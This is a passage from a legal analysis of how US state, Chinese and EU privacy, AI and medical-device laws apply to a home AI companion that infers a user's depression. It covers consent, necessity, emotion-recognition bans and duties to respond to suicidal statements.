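### Colorado's consent rule and its 24-hour exception

Colorado does require the maker to ask for consent. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* define sensitive data inferences as "inferences made by a Controller based on Personal Data" that the controller uses to indicate certain traits, including a "mental or physical health condition or diagnosis". The flag therefore counts as a sensitive data inference. The definition does not list emotions, so a note that the user sounded irritated at dinner would probably fall outside it.

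Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, a controller needs consent to process such inferences, unless the person is over 13 and the processing meets four conditions. The purpose of the processing must be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context. The controller must permanently delete the inference within 24 hours of collecting it or of finishing the processing, whichever comes first. It also must not pass the inference to a processor, an affiliate or a third party, or use it for any purpose other than the one it disclosed.

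The stored flag plainly exceeds the exception's time limit. The maker would have a better case if the companion detected a weary voice, spoke more softly for the evening and then erased the inference, provided users would expect it to do so. But a cloud provider working for the maker is a processor, so a maker that relies on another company's servers would have trouble using the exception. Drawing the inference on the device would make the exception easier to use.

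The maker might try to avoid the time limit by deleting the companion's conclusion every night and inferring it again each morning from stored sleep and speech data, but Colorado's examples make that risky. If a company uses location data to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim, the location data become sensitive. By the same logic, sleep records become sensitive once the companion uses them to infer depression, and the exception covers only the inference. Taken literally, though, this reading would leave the exception almost nothing to cover, since every inference starts from some data. The rules do not specify how the two provisions fit together.

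A maker that uses the exception must also describe the short-lived inferences in its privacy notice and explain in its data protection assessment how it deletes them and verifies the deletion. This is feasible for a built-in detector but much harder for a general model's incidental inferences.

Colorado users can see inferences too. The Colorado Department of Law counts them among the "specific pieces" of data a company must provide on request, and tells companies to avoid incomprehensible internal codes. A maker that labeled the flag "wellbeing level 2" would have to explain what level 2 means. The user can then have the flag deleted, because Colorado's deletion right covers personal data concerning her, not just data collected from her.

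The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) dealt mainly with minors. They kept the provision on inferences and proposed no change to the 24-hour exception.

### Washington's law on health data

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers only health data, but defines them broadly as personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes information that a company processes to link a person to a health condition, even if it is "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by machine learning. The act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive". A company that infers that someone is depressed has therefore collected health data, even if it had collected none before.

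The state's Attorney General gives examples of what counts as health data in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025). A record that someone bought toilet paper normally does not count, but data from an app that tracks digestion does. So does the "pregnancy prediction score" that, according to press reports from 2012, a retailer gave shoppers based on their purchases. The act does not cover ordinary data unless a company uses it to identify someone's health status. For example, a purchase of non-prescription medicine counts only if the company infers something about the buyer's health from it, whereas the EU's top court has treated such orders as health data in themselves.

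The companion's flag is clearly covered, but the low-sugar menu is harder to classify. The maker did not set out to detect diabetes, but if the model uses the insulin pen to choose the dishes, the maker is arguably processing the image to associate the user with a health condition.

Some of the raw data may be covered even if the companion infers nothing from it. The act's list of health data includes vital signs, which probably covers the pulse readings from the wristband. The list also includes biometric data, which covers "voice recordings, from which an identifier template can be extracted". An identifier template is a set of measurements that software can use to recognize a speaker, and many kitchen recordings are clear enough to produce one. A companion could therefore be collecting "health data" as soon as it processes a voice in an identifiable form, whatever the person is talking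 about.

The maker may collect health data if the user consents or if it needs the data for a product or service she requested. If she buys the companion to play music, detecting depression is not part of what she requested, so the maker needs her consent. If she turns on a feature called "watch for signs of depression", the maker could rely on that request. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

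The maker needs a second, separate consent to share the flag, again unless sharing is necessary for something the user requested. Passing the flag to a cloud provider that acts only on the maker's instructions does not count as sharing. To sell the flag to an insurer, the maker would need the user's signature on a document that names the insurer, describes the data and expires after a year. The maker could not require her to sign in order to use the companion.

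The user can see the flag and get a list of the third parties and affiliates that received it. If she asks the maker to delete it, the maker must also erase it from backups, which may take up to six months, and tell the recipients, who must delete it too. This deletion right is stronger than California's, which may not cover the flag.

### Maryland's limit on what consent can permit

In Colorado and Washington, a maker that wants to do more with the flag can usually ask for consent. The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (Maryland General Assembly, 2024) largely removes that option. Under the current text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a controller may collect, process or share sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the person requested. It may not sell sensitive data. According to Mondaq's *Maryland Law Raises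 Bar on Sensitive Data, Data Minimization and Children's Privacy*, the necessity rule applies "regardless of consent". According to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*, so does the ban on sales.

Another paragraph of the act requires consent before a company processes personal data for a purpose incompatible with those it disclosed. That paragraph is a separate prohibition, and its consent exception does not lift the ban on unnecessary uses of sensitive data, so a maker could not rely on it to justify extra uses of a user's flag.

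If a Maryland user turns on depression alerts, the maker can produce the flag and show it to her, because she asked for that service. It probably cannot keep her flag and recordings to train next year's model, even if she ticks a box agreeing to it, because it doesn't need to keep them to provide this year's alerts. It also cannot sell the flag to an insurer or use it to advertise a therapy app. The maker may send the flag to her doctor if she tells the companion to, because the act does not treat a disclosure she directs as a sale.

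The user's choice still matters in Maryland, because her request determines what is necessary. This gives the maker a reason to describe its product broadly, for example as a "complete wellbeing companion" that needs every inference it can draw. The Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* offers some protection against this. For ordinary personal data, it ties what is reasonably necessary to what a reasonable consumer would expect. "Strictly necessary" presumably demands more, but the guidance does not explain how much more. Bloomberg Government expects enforcement to settle how far the rule reaches.

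Accuracy should also count in deciding whether data are strictly necessary. If wristband data detect depression as reliably alone as with kitchen audio, the audio is hard to justify as strictly necessary. A detector that performs no better than chance cannot be necessary for an alert service either, because it does not provide one. The maker's home test could therefore serve as legal evidence in Maryland.

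The law protects users who would agree under pressure or without reading, and it stops a company from earning more by getting more people to click "yes". But it also prevents some people from agreeing to things they want. A user who recovered from depression might gladly give the maker her data to improve the detector for others, and Maryland's rule would probably forbid that use. For a home companion, the protection seems worth this restriction, since few users could foresee what a year of recordings might reveal. An exception for properly supervised research would make the law less restrictive.

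The act took effect in October 2025, but Kelley Drye's *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)* explains that it does not apply to processing before April 1, 2026. An amendment, *Ch. 874* (Maryland General Assembly, 2026), soon added "data inferred by a controller based on personal data" to the definition of sensitive data, where the controller uses them to indicate a sensitive trait. Covington's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026) reports that the amendment became law without the governor's signature and took effect on July 1.

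The original act probably already covered the "low mood" flag, since it protects data that a company "uses to identify" someone's mental health. The amendment matters more for other traits. A companion might infer a user's religion from when she prays, or her sexual orientation from who stays overnight. The maker can no longer argue that such inferences aren't sensitive just because nobody disclosed the information.

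Maryland users can see the data a company holds about them. Usercentrics' *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act (MODPA)* says the deletion right covers data "provided by, or obtained about" the person. This wording is wider than California's and probably covers the flag.

### Enforcement by the FTC and the states

A user in a state without a privacy law of this kind depends mainly on the FTC. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Act does not list categories of sensitive data or require consent to an inference.

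In August 2022, the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker that sold mobile phone location data. The agency argued that buyers could use the data to track people to abortion clinics, places of worship and shelters. A lawyers' note published on JD Supra around that time lists the case as a sign of the agency's interest in sensitive inferences. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because the FTC had not shown that the alleged injury was likely enough. The agency filed a more detailed complaint, and the judge allowed the case to proceed in February 2024.

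The FTC addressed inferences more directly in its case against Gravy Analytics, another location data broker. It accused the company of unfairly selling conclusions it had drawn from people's movements about their health, religion and politics. The order became final in January 2025. A companion maker that sold its "low mood" flags would be doing something very similar with data from inside the home.

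The General Motors case is an even closer comparison, because the company's product also sensed people in their daily lives. The FTC alleged that the company collected drivers' locations and habits, such as hard braking and late-night driving, without properly informed consent. It then sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices. The final order of January 2026 bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

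The FTC has also acted against makers of home devices. In 2023, the government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for too long, and an order required the company to delete some of them. The FTC accused Amazon's subsidiary Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Neither case was about sensitive inferences, but companion makers keep the same kinds of recordings.

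An FTC settlement binds only the companies it names, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Other makers can still learn from these cases what to avoid, but they can't be sure a practice is lawful just because the cases don't mention it.

State enforcement is growing too. In July 2025, California's Attorney General reached a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. He alleged that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, including titles suggesting that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. An advertiser could infer from such a title that the reader was ill, even without Healthline labeling them as ill. Mondaq treats the case as a sign that states want companies to limit their use of health-related data.

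Who can sue also differs between states. In Washington, both individuals and the Attorney General can sue, so a maker could face claims from many users at once. In an early case under Washington's act, a resident sued Amazon in February 2025 over location data collected through other companies' apps. Maryland leaves enforcement of its act to the Attorney General, who can seek up to $10,000 per violation and up to $25,000 for repeated ones. Until April 2027, the Attorney General has to consider giving a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

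### China's test of necessity and separate consent

China has a general national law, the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It defines personal information as any information related to an identified or identifiable person, except anonymized information. A flag stored under the user's account easily fits this definition, although the law does not mention inferences.

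Under Article 28, personal information is sensitive if a leak or illegal use could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. Examples include health, biometric data, religious belief, financial accounts, a person's movements and any information about children under 14. Because the list is open, China's law could cover conclusions that Article 9 of the GDPR leaves out. A long record of when the user cried or lost her temper might count even if it contained no information about illness.

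The maker may process sensitive information only for a specific purpose and with sufficient necessity, and must protect it strictly. If the maker relies on consent, as a companion maker normally would, it also needs "separate consent", which the user gives specifically for that processing. A single button that accepts the terms of use, the microphone and the depression detector together would not count as separate consent. The maker must also tell the user why it needs the information and how the processing could affect her.

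China requires both consent and necessity, so its rule is stricter than Washington's, where either is enough. It also differs from Maryland's rule, where an inference that is necessary for the requested service needs no separate consent. In China, the maker also cannot refuse to provide the companion because a user declines, unless the information is necessary for the product. A companion that plays music should therefore still work for someone who does not want it to monitor her mood.

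She can ask for a copy of the flag and have inaccurate information corrected. If she withdraws her consent, the maker has to delete the flag unless the law requires it to keep the data. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue.

As of August 2026, no Chinese court had issued a final judgment against the operator of an embodied AI system, so the closest precedents involve other technologies. In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings companies had used without her permission to create and sell a synthetic voice. It held that the law protects an AI-generated voice if the public can recognize the person behind it. A companion maker that wants to turn a user's voice into a product would also need the user's permission for that use.

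Chinese prosecutors can also act on behalf of the public. In a case published in January 2026, prosecutors in Chongqing found more than 100,000 facial records in a residential compound's access system. Some belonged to children under 14 whose guardians had not given separate consent. Residents would have had little reason to sue individually, and the same may be true of people monitored by an AI companion.

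Separate consent is difficult to apply to a device that senses continuously. The user would have to know what the device collects and when, and a general model may use the data in ways nobody planned when she agreed. Some Chinese legal scholars therefore want the law to rely less on formal consent and more on what people reasonably expect in each setting. Under this approach, which is based on contextual integrity, a home robot on a security patrol might properly film a bedroom, but its maker could not use the same footage to recommend products.

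This approach would suit the companion in some ways, because it would require the maker to justify each use. But people have not yet settled on what to expect from robots in their homes, and companies could shape those expectations by selling intrusive products first. Fixed technical limits, such as a seven-day cap on how long a home robot keeps data, would be easier to check. A cap that covered only raw recordings would still let the companion keep daily sleep totals and detect a two-week change. If the cap also covered those totals, the maker could not run its depression detector as planned.

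China has begun to add technical standards to its general law. In February 2026, national authorities issued a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI that covers limits on sensing, biometric data collection and visible signs of a device's privacy status. Shenzhen requires devices in its pilot programs to store data locally and let people switch off the sensors with one click. These measures could protect users who never read a privacy notice.

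### The "low mood" flag under each law

The table covers the case where an adult bought the companion for herself, and the maker is large enough for each law to apply and stores the flag under her account.

| Law | Does it cover the flag? | What the maker needs | Can the user see the flag? | Can she have it deleted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | No | Nothing under this law | No right under this law | No right under this law |
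| California | Yes | Notice and proportionate use; no prior consent, but she can limit its use | Yes, unless the flag itself is a trade secret | Unclear; the right covers data collected from her |
| Colorado | Yes | Consent, since a stored flag fails the 24-hour exception | Yes, with any codes explained | Yes |
| Washington | Yes | Consent, or necessity for a service she requested; separate consent or necessity to share; signed authorization to sell | Yes, with a list of recipients | Yes, including backups and recipients' copies |
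| Maryland | Yes | Strict necessity for a service she requested; consent is no substitute, and the maker cannot sell the flag | Yes | Probably |
| China | Almost certainly, as sensitive information | A specific purpose, sufficient necessity and, normally, separate consent | Yes | Yes, if she withdraws consent, unless the law requires the maker to keep it |

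## Checking for rules that forbid, license or require the inference

The companion's maker can satisfy many of the data laws that cover the "low mood" flag if the user agrees. But her agreement doesn't affect rules that depend on what a system does, where people use it or what its maker claims it can do. Even if users want these devices, EU law forbids an employer to provide one that monitors employees for burnout, and a maker needs a regulator's permission to sell a wristband for diagnosing depression. A few rules require providers to detect something about their users.

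### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, applies alongside the GDPR. It places most duties on providers, which put a system on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use it professionally. The companion's maker is a provider, and an employer that hands out companions is a deployer. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, as the European Commission (2026) confirms in its transparency guidelines.

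The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, discuss many borderline cases. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators will probably follow them.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not be good enough to identify anyone. The term covers faces, voices, gait, typing rhythm and heartbeats, but not the content of a written text. If the companion infers sadness from the wording of an email, the Act does not treat this as emotion recognition. In the experiment where a humanoid robot talked to 20 people, the module that read faces would count as emotion recognition, but the module that analyzed what people said probably would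 not.

The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a driver who is falling asleep does not count as emotion recognition. A system that detects a smile counts only if it also infers an emotion from it, such as happiness.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave it unclear whether detecting depression counts as emotion recognition. The Commission writes that identifying whether someone is sick does not count, which would exclude depression because it is an illness. But it also lists detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition, and it treats a depression detector in an office as a banned system. A company that makes a depression detector using voice, face or pulse should therefore assume that it meets the definition of emotion recognition.

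| What the companion concludes, and from what | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| The user was sad at dinner, from her tone of voice | Yes |
| She is sad, from the wording of an email | No, because text is not biometric data |
| She is tired, from her eyelids | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| She smiled four times | No, unless the companion uses this to infer an emotion |
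| She is probably depressed, from her voice and pulse | Probably |
| She is probably depressed, from closed curtains and missed calls | Probably not, because neither is biometric data |

General models fit this definition poorly. A model may detect weariness in a user's voice while setting a timer, although nobody built it for the purpose of recognizing emotions. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines suggests that, for the workplace ban, it may be enough that a technology can infer emotions when a company puts it on the market. Read literally, the footnote would cover many voice assistants sold to offices, which the Commission is very unlikely to have intended.

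### The ban at work and in education

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission attributes the ban to the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students, and to doubts about whether the technology works.

The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, temporary sites and virtual spaces, and it protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. This ban stops a call center from tracking its employees' anger through their voices, but not its customers' anger. Software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls is unlawful even if the employer wants to prevent conflict. An employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach the people who decide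 on promotions and have no effect on the employment relationship.

In education, whether the ban applies depends on the institution's role. A student may choose to use a language app that infers her emotions, but a school may not require her to use it. Software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam is outside the ban if it is used only to detect cheating, but becomes unlawful if it also infers that they are anxious.

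The medical exception is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. It rules out general stress monitoring and says that systems for detecting burnout or depression remain unlawful at work and in education. A system that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions would qualify. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer could not rely on it to prevent theft. It might cover stress detection for someone who operates dangerous machinery, but the employer would have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and could not use the data to assess performance.

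The ban on emotion inference has no exception for consent. The EU does write consent into some bans. In July 2026, it added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, but it left the emotion inference ban unchanged. The lack of an exception seems right for the workplace, where few people can comfortably refuse a device that their manager recommends.

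### The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits

Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership. This ban applies everywhere, including at home, so the companion may not infer its user's sexual orientation from her face or voice, even if she asks it to.

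The ban covers fewer categories than the GDPR's list of special categories, since it leaves out health, and it applies only to inferences from biometric data. The Commission excludes sorting people by clothes or accessories, so the ban would cover inferring a religion from a face or a tattoo but not from a cross on a necklace. It probably wouldn't cover the companion inferring a user's sexual orientation from the names of her overnight guests either. Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply.

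The Act regulates a system as high-risk when it infers health from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that detects early signs of disease in the way patients walk. By the same logic, a wristband that inferred pregnancy from pulse data would probably be high-risk. A system that estimated someone's age or gender would not be, because neither is a special category of data under the GDPR.

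### High-risk duties and the dates that now apply

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is lawful in principle but counts as high-risk. The draft guidelines give an example very similar to the companion, a smartwatch that uses voice and heart rate to monitor whether its wearer is sad, happy or bored, and suggests how to feel better. The European Commission classifies the watch as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Text-based AI companions are not automatically high-risk, but can be if their makers intend them to read emotions from voice or video calls.

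The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document it, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, though the Act sets no minimum percentage. A maker that had tested the companion in homes against users' own reports would already have much of the evidence it needs.

The maker has more time for this than the original Act allowed. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026, unlike the GDPR part. The amending regulation, which the European Union signed on July 8, postponed the high-risk duties but not the older bans.

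| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, and on biometric sorting by certain sensitive traits | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorization | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and for inferring health from biometric data | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

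A company that sells a high-risk system before the relevant date has to meet these duties only if it later makes significant changes to the system's design. The maker could therefore sell the companion in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it made such a change. This gap is probably temporary for a product whose maker keeps replacing the underlying model.

The draft guidelines may also change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

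### The duty to tell people

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell everyone the system senses, including children, that it is operating. They must do so by the time a person is first exposed to the system, and a sign, icon or spoken message can be enough. The Act does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, but data protection law does. The European Commission stresses that giving notice does not make an unlawful use lawful.

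This duty does not apply to the companion's user at home, because she is not a deployer. The maker is a provider, but it can also be a deployer if it decides how and for what purposes to use the system. A maker that runs the analysis on its own servers and decides what happens to the results might qualify, but the guidelines do not cover this case. If the maker is not a deployer, nobody has to give this notice. The maker can avoid the problem by having the companion announce the feature.

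### When a health inference makes a product a medical device

Whether medical device law covers a product depends on the product's intended use. In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, among other purposes. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion and describes its more lenient policy for low-risk wellness products.

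A dispute over a wristband shows why this boundary matters. In May 2025, the American company WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights, which gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. On July 14, the FDA told WHOOP in a *Warning Letter* (2025) that it was selling an unauthorized medical device.

WHOOP had argued that the feature was for wellness and did not diagnose anything. The FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever the maker calls it. The agency considered the company's statements, including its promise of "medical-grade" insights, and the design, which showed a target range in green, yellow and orange. WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, and some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The FDA also considered the feature risky because a falsely low estimate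 could reassure someone who needed treatment.

WHOOP kept selling the feature. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the FDA's letter "regulatory overreach", according to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025). He pointed out that the agency let companies offer heart rate and breathing features for wellness, that WHOOP told users the feature did not diagnose conditions, and that users had to calibrate it with an ordinary cuff.

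The FDA then moved toward WHOOP's position in January 2026, when it revised its guidance to allow some wellness products to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without a needle or implant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the product must be low-risk, and its maker must not intend it for diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease, or as a substitute for an authorized device. The product also must not prompt a specific clinical action, and the guidance limits the display of values that mimic clinical ones.

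According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a wearable may, for example, show blood pressure next to sleep and pulse data if it mentions no disease. It may also estimate glucose to show the effect of meals if the maker warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. A glucose sensor with microneedles does not qualify as a general wellness product, because the FDA does not consider even minimally invasive products low-risk.

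In its *Closeout Letter* (2026) of June 17, the FDA told WHOOP that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature, citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labeling. The letter applies only to the modified feature and does not decide whether it is a medical device or endorse its accuracy. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings.

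This outcome offers the companion's maker little reassurance. A company can present blood pressure as a wellness measure because healthy people have it too, but "probably depressed" names a disease and has no obvious wellness version. Renaming the flag would not help much, because the FDA judges intended use from a product's design and marketing as well as its label. Advertising early detection of depression, for example, would be advertising a medical purpose.

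A message that the user has slept badly for two weeks could still count as wellness. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a wellness product may suggest seeing a professional only if it does not refer to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold. The maker may therefore have to drop the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a cutoff score, from the message. This is perverse, since the questionnaire would help the user check whether the companion was right. A maker that wants to include it should seek clearance, as Apple did for its hypertension alert.

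The European rule is similar. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting a disease, but not if it is intended for lifestyle and wellbeing. Most diagnostic software needs an assessment by an independent body. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*, AI in a product that needs such an assessment is high-risk under the AI Act, whether or not it recognizes emotions. A depression detector that used only step counts and curtains could therefore avoid the rules on emotion recognition and still be high-risk as a medical device.

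### Duties to respond to suicidal statements

The EU restricts emotion recognition, but some US states require AI companions to respond when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user does this and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol under which the chatbot refers such users to a crisis line.

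Both duties depend on what the user expresses. If she tells the companion that she wants to die, it has to respond. The laws do not require the maker to search her sleep data for depression or to analyze her face. New York's law covers only what a user expresses to the companion, so it does not require the device to monitor her phone calls with friends.

California's rules exclude simple smart speakers, but only if they neither maintain a relationship across conversations nor tend to elicit emotional responses. A companion that has a memory and asks its user how she slept probably can't use that exclusion. From July 2027, operators in California will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made and use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Regulators should ensure that these requirements don't push companies to score everyone's mood.

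A maker can meet these duties without using emotion recognition as the EU defines it, because the companion can respond to the user's words alone. The maker still has to test the feature, because a keyword filter would react to "this traffic is killing me" and might miss "everyone would be better off without me".

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's approach may require more monitoring. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026. The measures took effect on July 15. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence as a growing risk of such services. According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, the measures limit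 how models behave and make providers liable.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft contained both kinds of duty. If a user explicitly said they intended to kill themselves, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also had to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction, which requires watching users who have said nothing about being unwell.

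Article 10 of the final measures contains a design requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. Before the maker adds any sensing for the Chinese market, its lawyers should compare the final wording with the draft, article by article, because the two kinds of duty require very different products.

The best argument for a duty to monitor is that people in serious trouble often do not say so, and a company that profits from their attachment should not be able to ignore that trouble. The argument against it is that depression detectors produce many false alarms, and companies would have to create sensitive data about everyone to find the few who need help. For emotions, the argument against monitoring seems stronger on present evidence. Dependence is different because a provider can measure much of it by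 tracking how long people use the product. Companies do not need a camera to give the reminder that the Chinese draft required after two hours of continuous use, or to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, as New York requires.

### Duties to establish a user's age

Some laws require companies to find out whether a user is a child, though not always by inference. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, companies that provide operating systems must ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and pass apps an age bracket based on the answer. In the United Kingdom, services that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks since July 2025. Accepted methods include estimating age from a face and checking an identity document.

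China's December 2025 draft rules required providers to be able to recognize minors and switch them to a special mode. An AI companion could recognize them by listening for a child's voice, but it would have to analyze every voice in the home. Asking the account holder who will use the device collects much less data, though parents may not answer truthfully.

In the EU, a deployer that estimates age from faces or voices generally has to tell people it is doing so, even though the draft guidelines do not treat age estimation as high-risk.

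### The companion at home, in an office and in a school

The table applies these rules to a companion that uses voice, face and pulse to detect depression. The last column is for a setting in New York or California.

| Setting | EU rules on inferring emotions | Medical device rules | Duty to respond to suicidal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Lawful in principle; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Apply if the maker intends it to detect depression | Yes, if the product counts as an AI companion |
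| Office | Forbidden; the medical exception does not cover depression detection | Apply, but a CE mark probably does not lift the EU ban | Usually not, if the employer uses it only for business purposes |
| School | Forbidden if the school uses or requires it | Same as in an office | Depends on whether the product counts as an AI companion |

The maker has the most freedom when the companion is used at home, but the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities still apply. A companion that waited until its user felt low and then persuaded her to buy something harmful could violate these bans. The home may also be a workplace, for example for a paid carer who visits every day. The companion should not assess the carer's mood, and the maker can make this less likely by analyzing only the user's voice.

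If the user works from home, her home might count as a workplace during office hours, because the term includes virtual spaces and self-employment. The ban is meant to address an imbalance of power, so it would be strange to apply it to a device that she bought for herself and whose results her employer never sees. This changes if the employer pays for the companion or receives reports from it, even reports without names.

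An employer could try to avoid the AI Act's ban by analyzing the wording of employees' emails instead of their voices. The ban would not apply, because text is not biometric data, but the GDPR and employment law would. This is a weakness in the ban, because an employee has as much to fear from a manager who learns of her depression through her emails as through her voice. An employer could lawfully use a companion that warns a forklift driver who is falling asleep, provided it detects only fatigue.

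A school that placed companions in its classrooms would break the ban twice if the companions read the emotions of both students and teachers. It could still offer a text-based assistant that responds when a student writes that she wants to hurt herself. A student could also use her own companion while doing homework at home, but the school could not make her use the companion's emotion features or ask to see the results.

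## Asking the user for consent and judging whether it is valid

The EU's bans on reading emotions at work and in education do not cover a companion that an adult buys for her own home. The maker still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR before the companion may infer that she is depressed, and for a consumer product that exception is usually explicit consent. People accept most of the requests they see on their devices, so a recorded "yes" is weak evidence that she understood the request or wanted the inference.

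### What makes consent valid under the GDPR

Under the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous." The maker must be able to prove that the user consented, and must keep its request for consent separate from other matters, such as the warranty. The user can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

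"Unambiguous" means that she has to do something to agree. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a box the company has already ticked does not count. Explicit consent also requires an express statement. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), she can make one by filling in an online form, signing a document or confirming orally. A spoken "yes" to a device without a screen could therefore be enough, but the maker would have to prove what the companion had asked and who had answered. Both are easier to prove if the request is sent to her phone.

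Even when a user's consent is valid, the GDPR still requires the assistant's maker to treat her fairly and collect only the data needed for the purpose.

### When another legal ground could serve

CIPL (2024), a company-backed think tank, argues that lawmakers rely too heavily on consent and should make more use of other grounds, such as contractual necessity and legitimate interest. This makes sense for much of what the companion does. For example, it has to process the user's voice to play the song she asks for, so a consent box would add nothing.

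But neither ground lifts the prohibition in Article 9. The EDPB gives the example of a company that makes ski goggles to a customer's eye prescription. The company can't make them without the prescription, yet it still needs explicit consent. The EDPB accepts this consent as freely given because customers can buy standard goggles instead.

Other Article 9 exceptions could apply in special cases. If a psychiatrist prescribes the companion, the clinic may be able to rely on the health care exception, provided that everyone who handles the data has a duty of professional secrecy. If the user is unconscious, the vital interests exception could let the companion tell an ambulance crew about her insulin. This exception covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent, so the maker could not use it to monitor someone who simply hasn't answered. The maker also has to choose its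 legal ground in advance, because the EDPB does not let a company switch grounds if the user's consent turns out to be invalid.

### A free choice about one purpose at a time

Asking users to accept the terms of use, the microphone and the depression detector with a single button is as much of a problem in the EU as in China. The EDPB presumes that consent is not freely given if people can only use a service by agreeing to data processing it doesn't need. The European Commission calls this "tied consent" and gives the example of a film service that asks customers for their sexual orientation. The maker therefore has to offer the companion without the detector.

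Users may lack a free choice even when consent has its own button. *Consumer Consent Regulation* (Strausz, 2025) uses an economic model to show that companies can get around consent rules by making unattractive offers to people who refuse. The model concerns price discrimination, but companion makers could use the same loophole. If the companion cost €200 with monitoring and €600 without it, many people could not afford to refuse. Relatives can also apply pressure. A daughter who buys the companion for her mother can't consent on her behalf, and the mother may agree only to please her, so the maker should ask the mother herself, in private.

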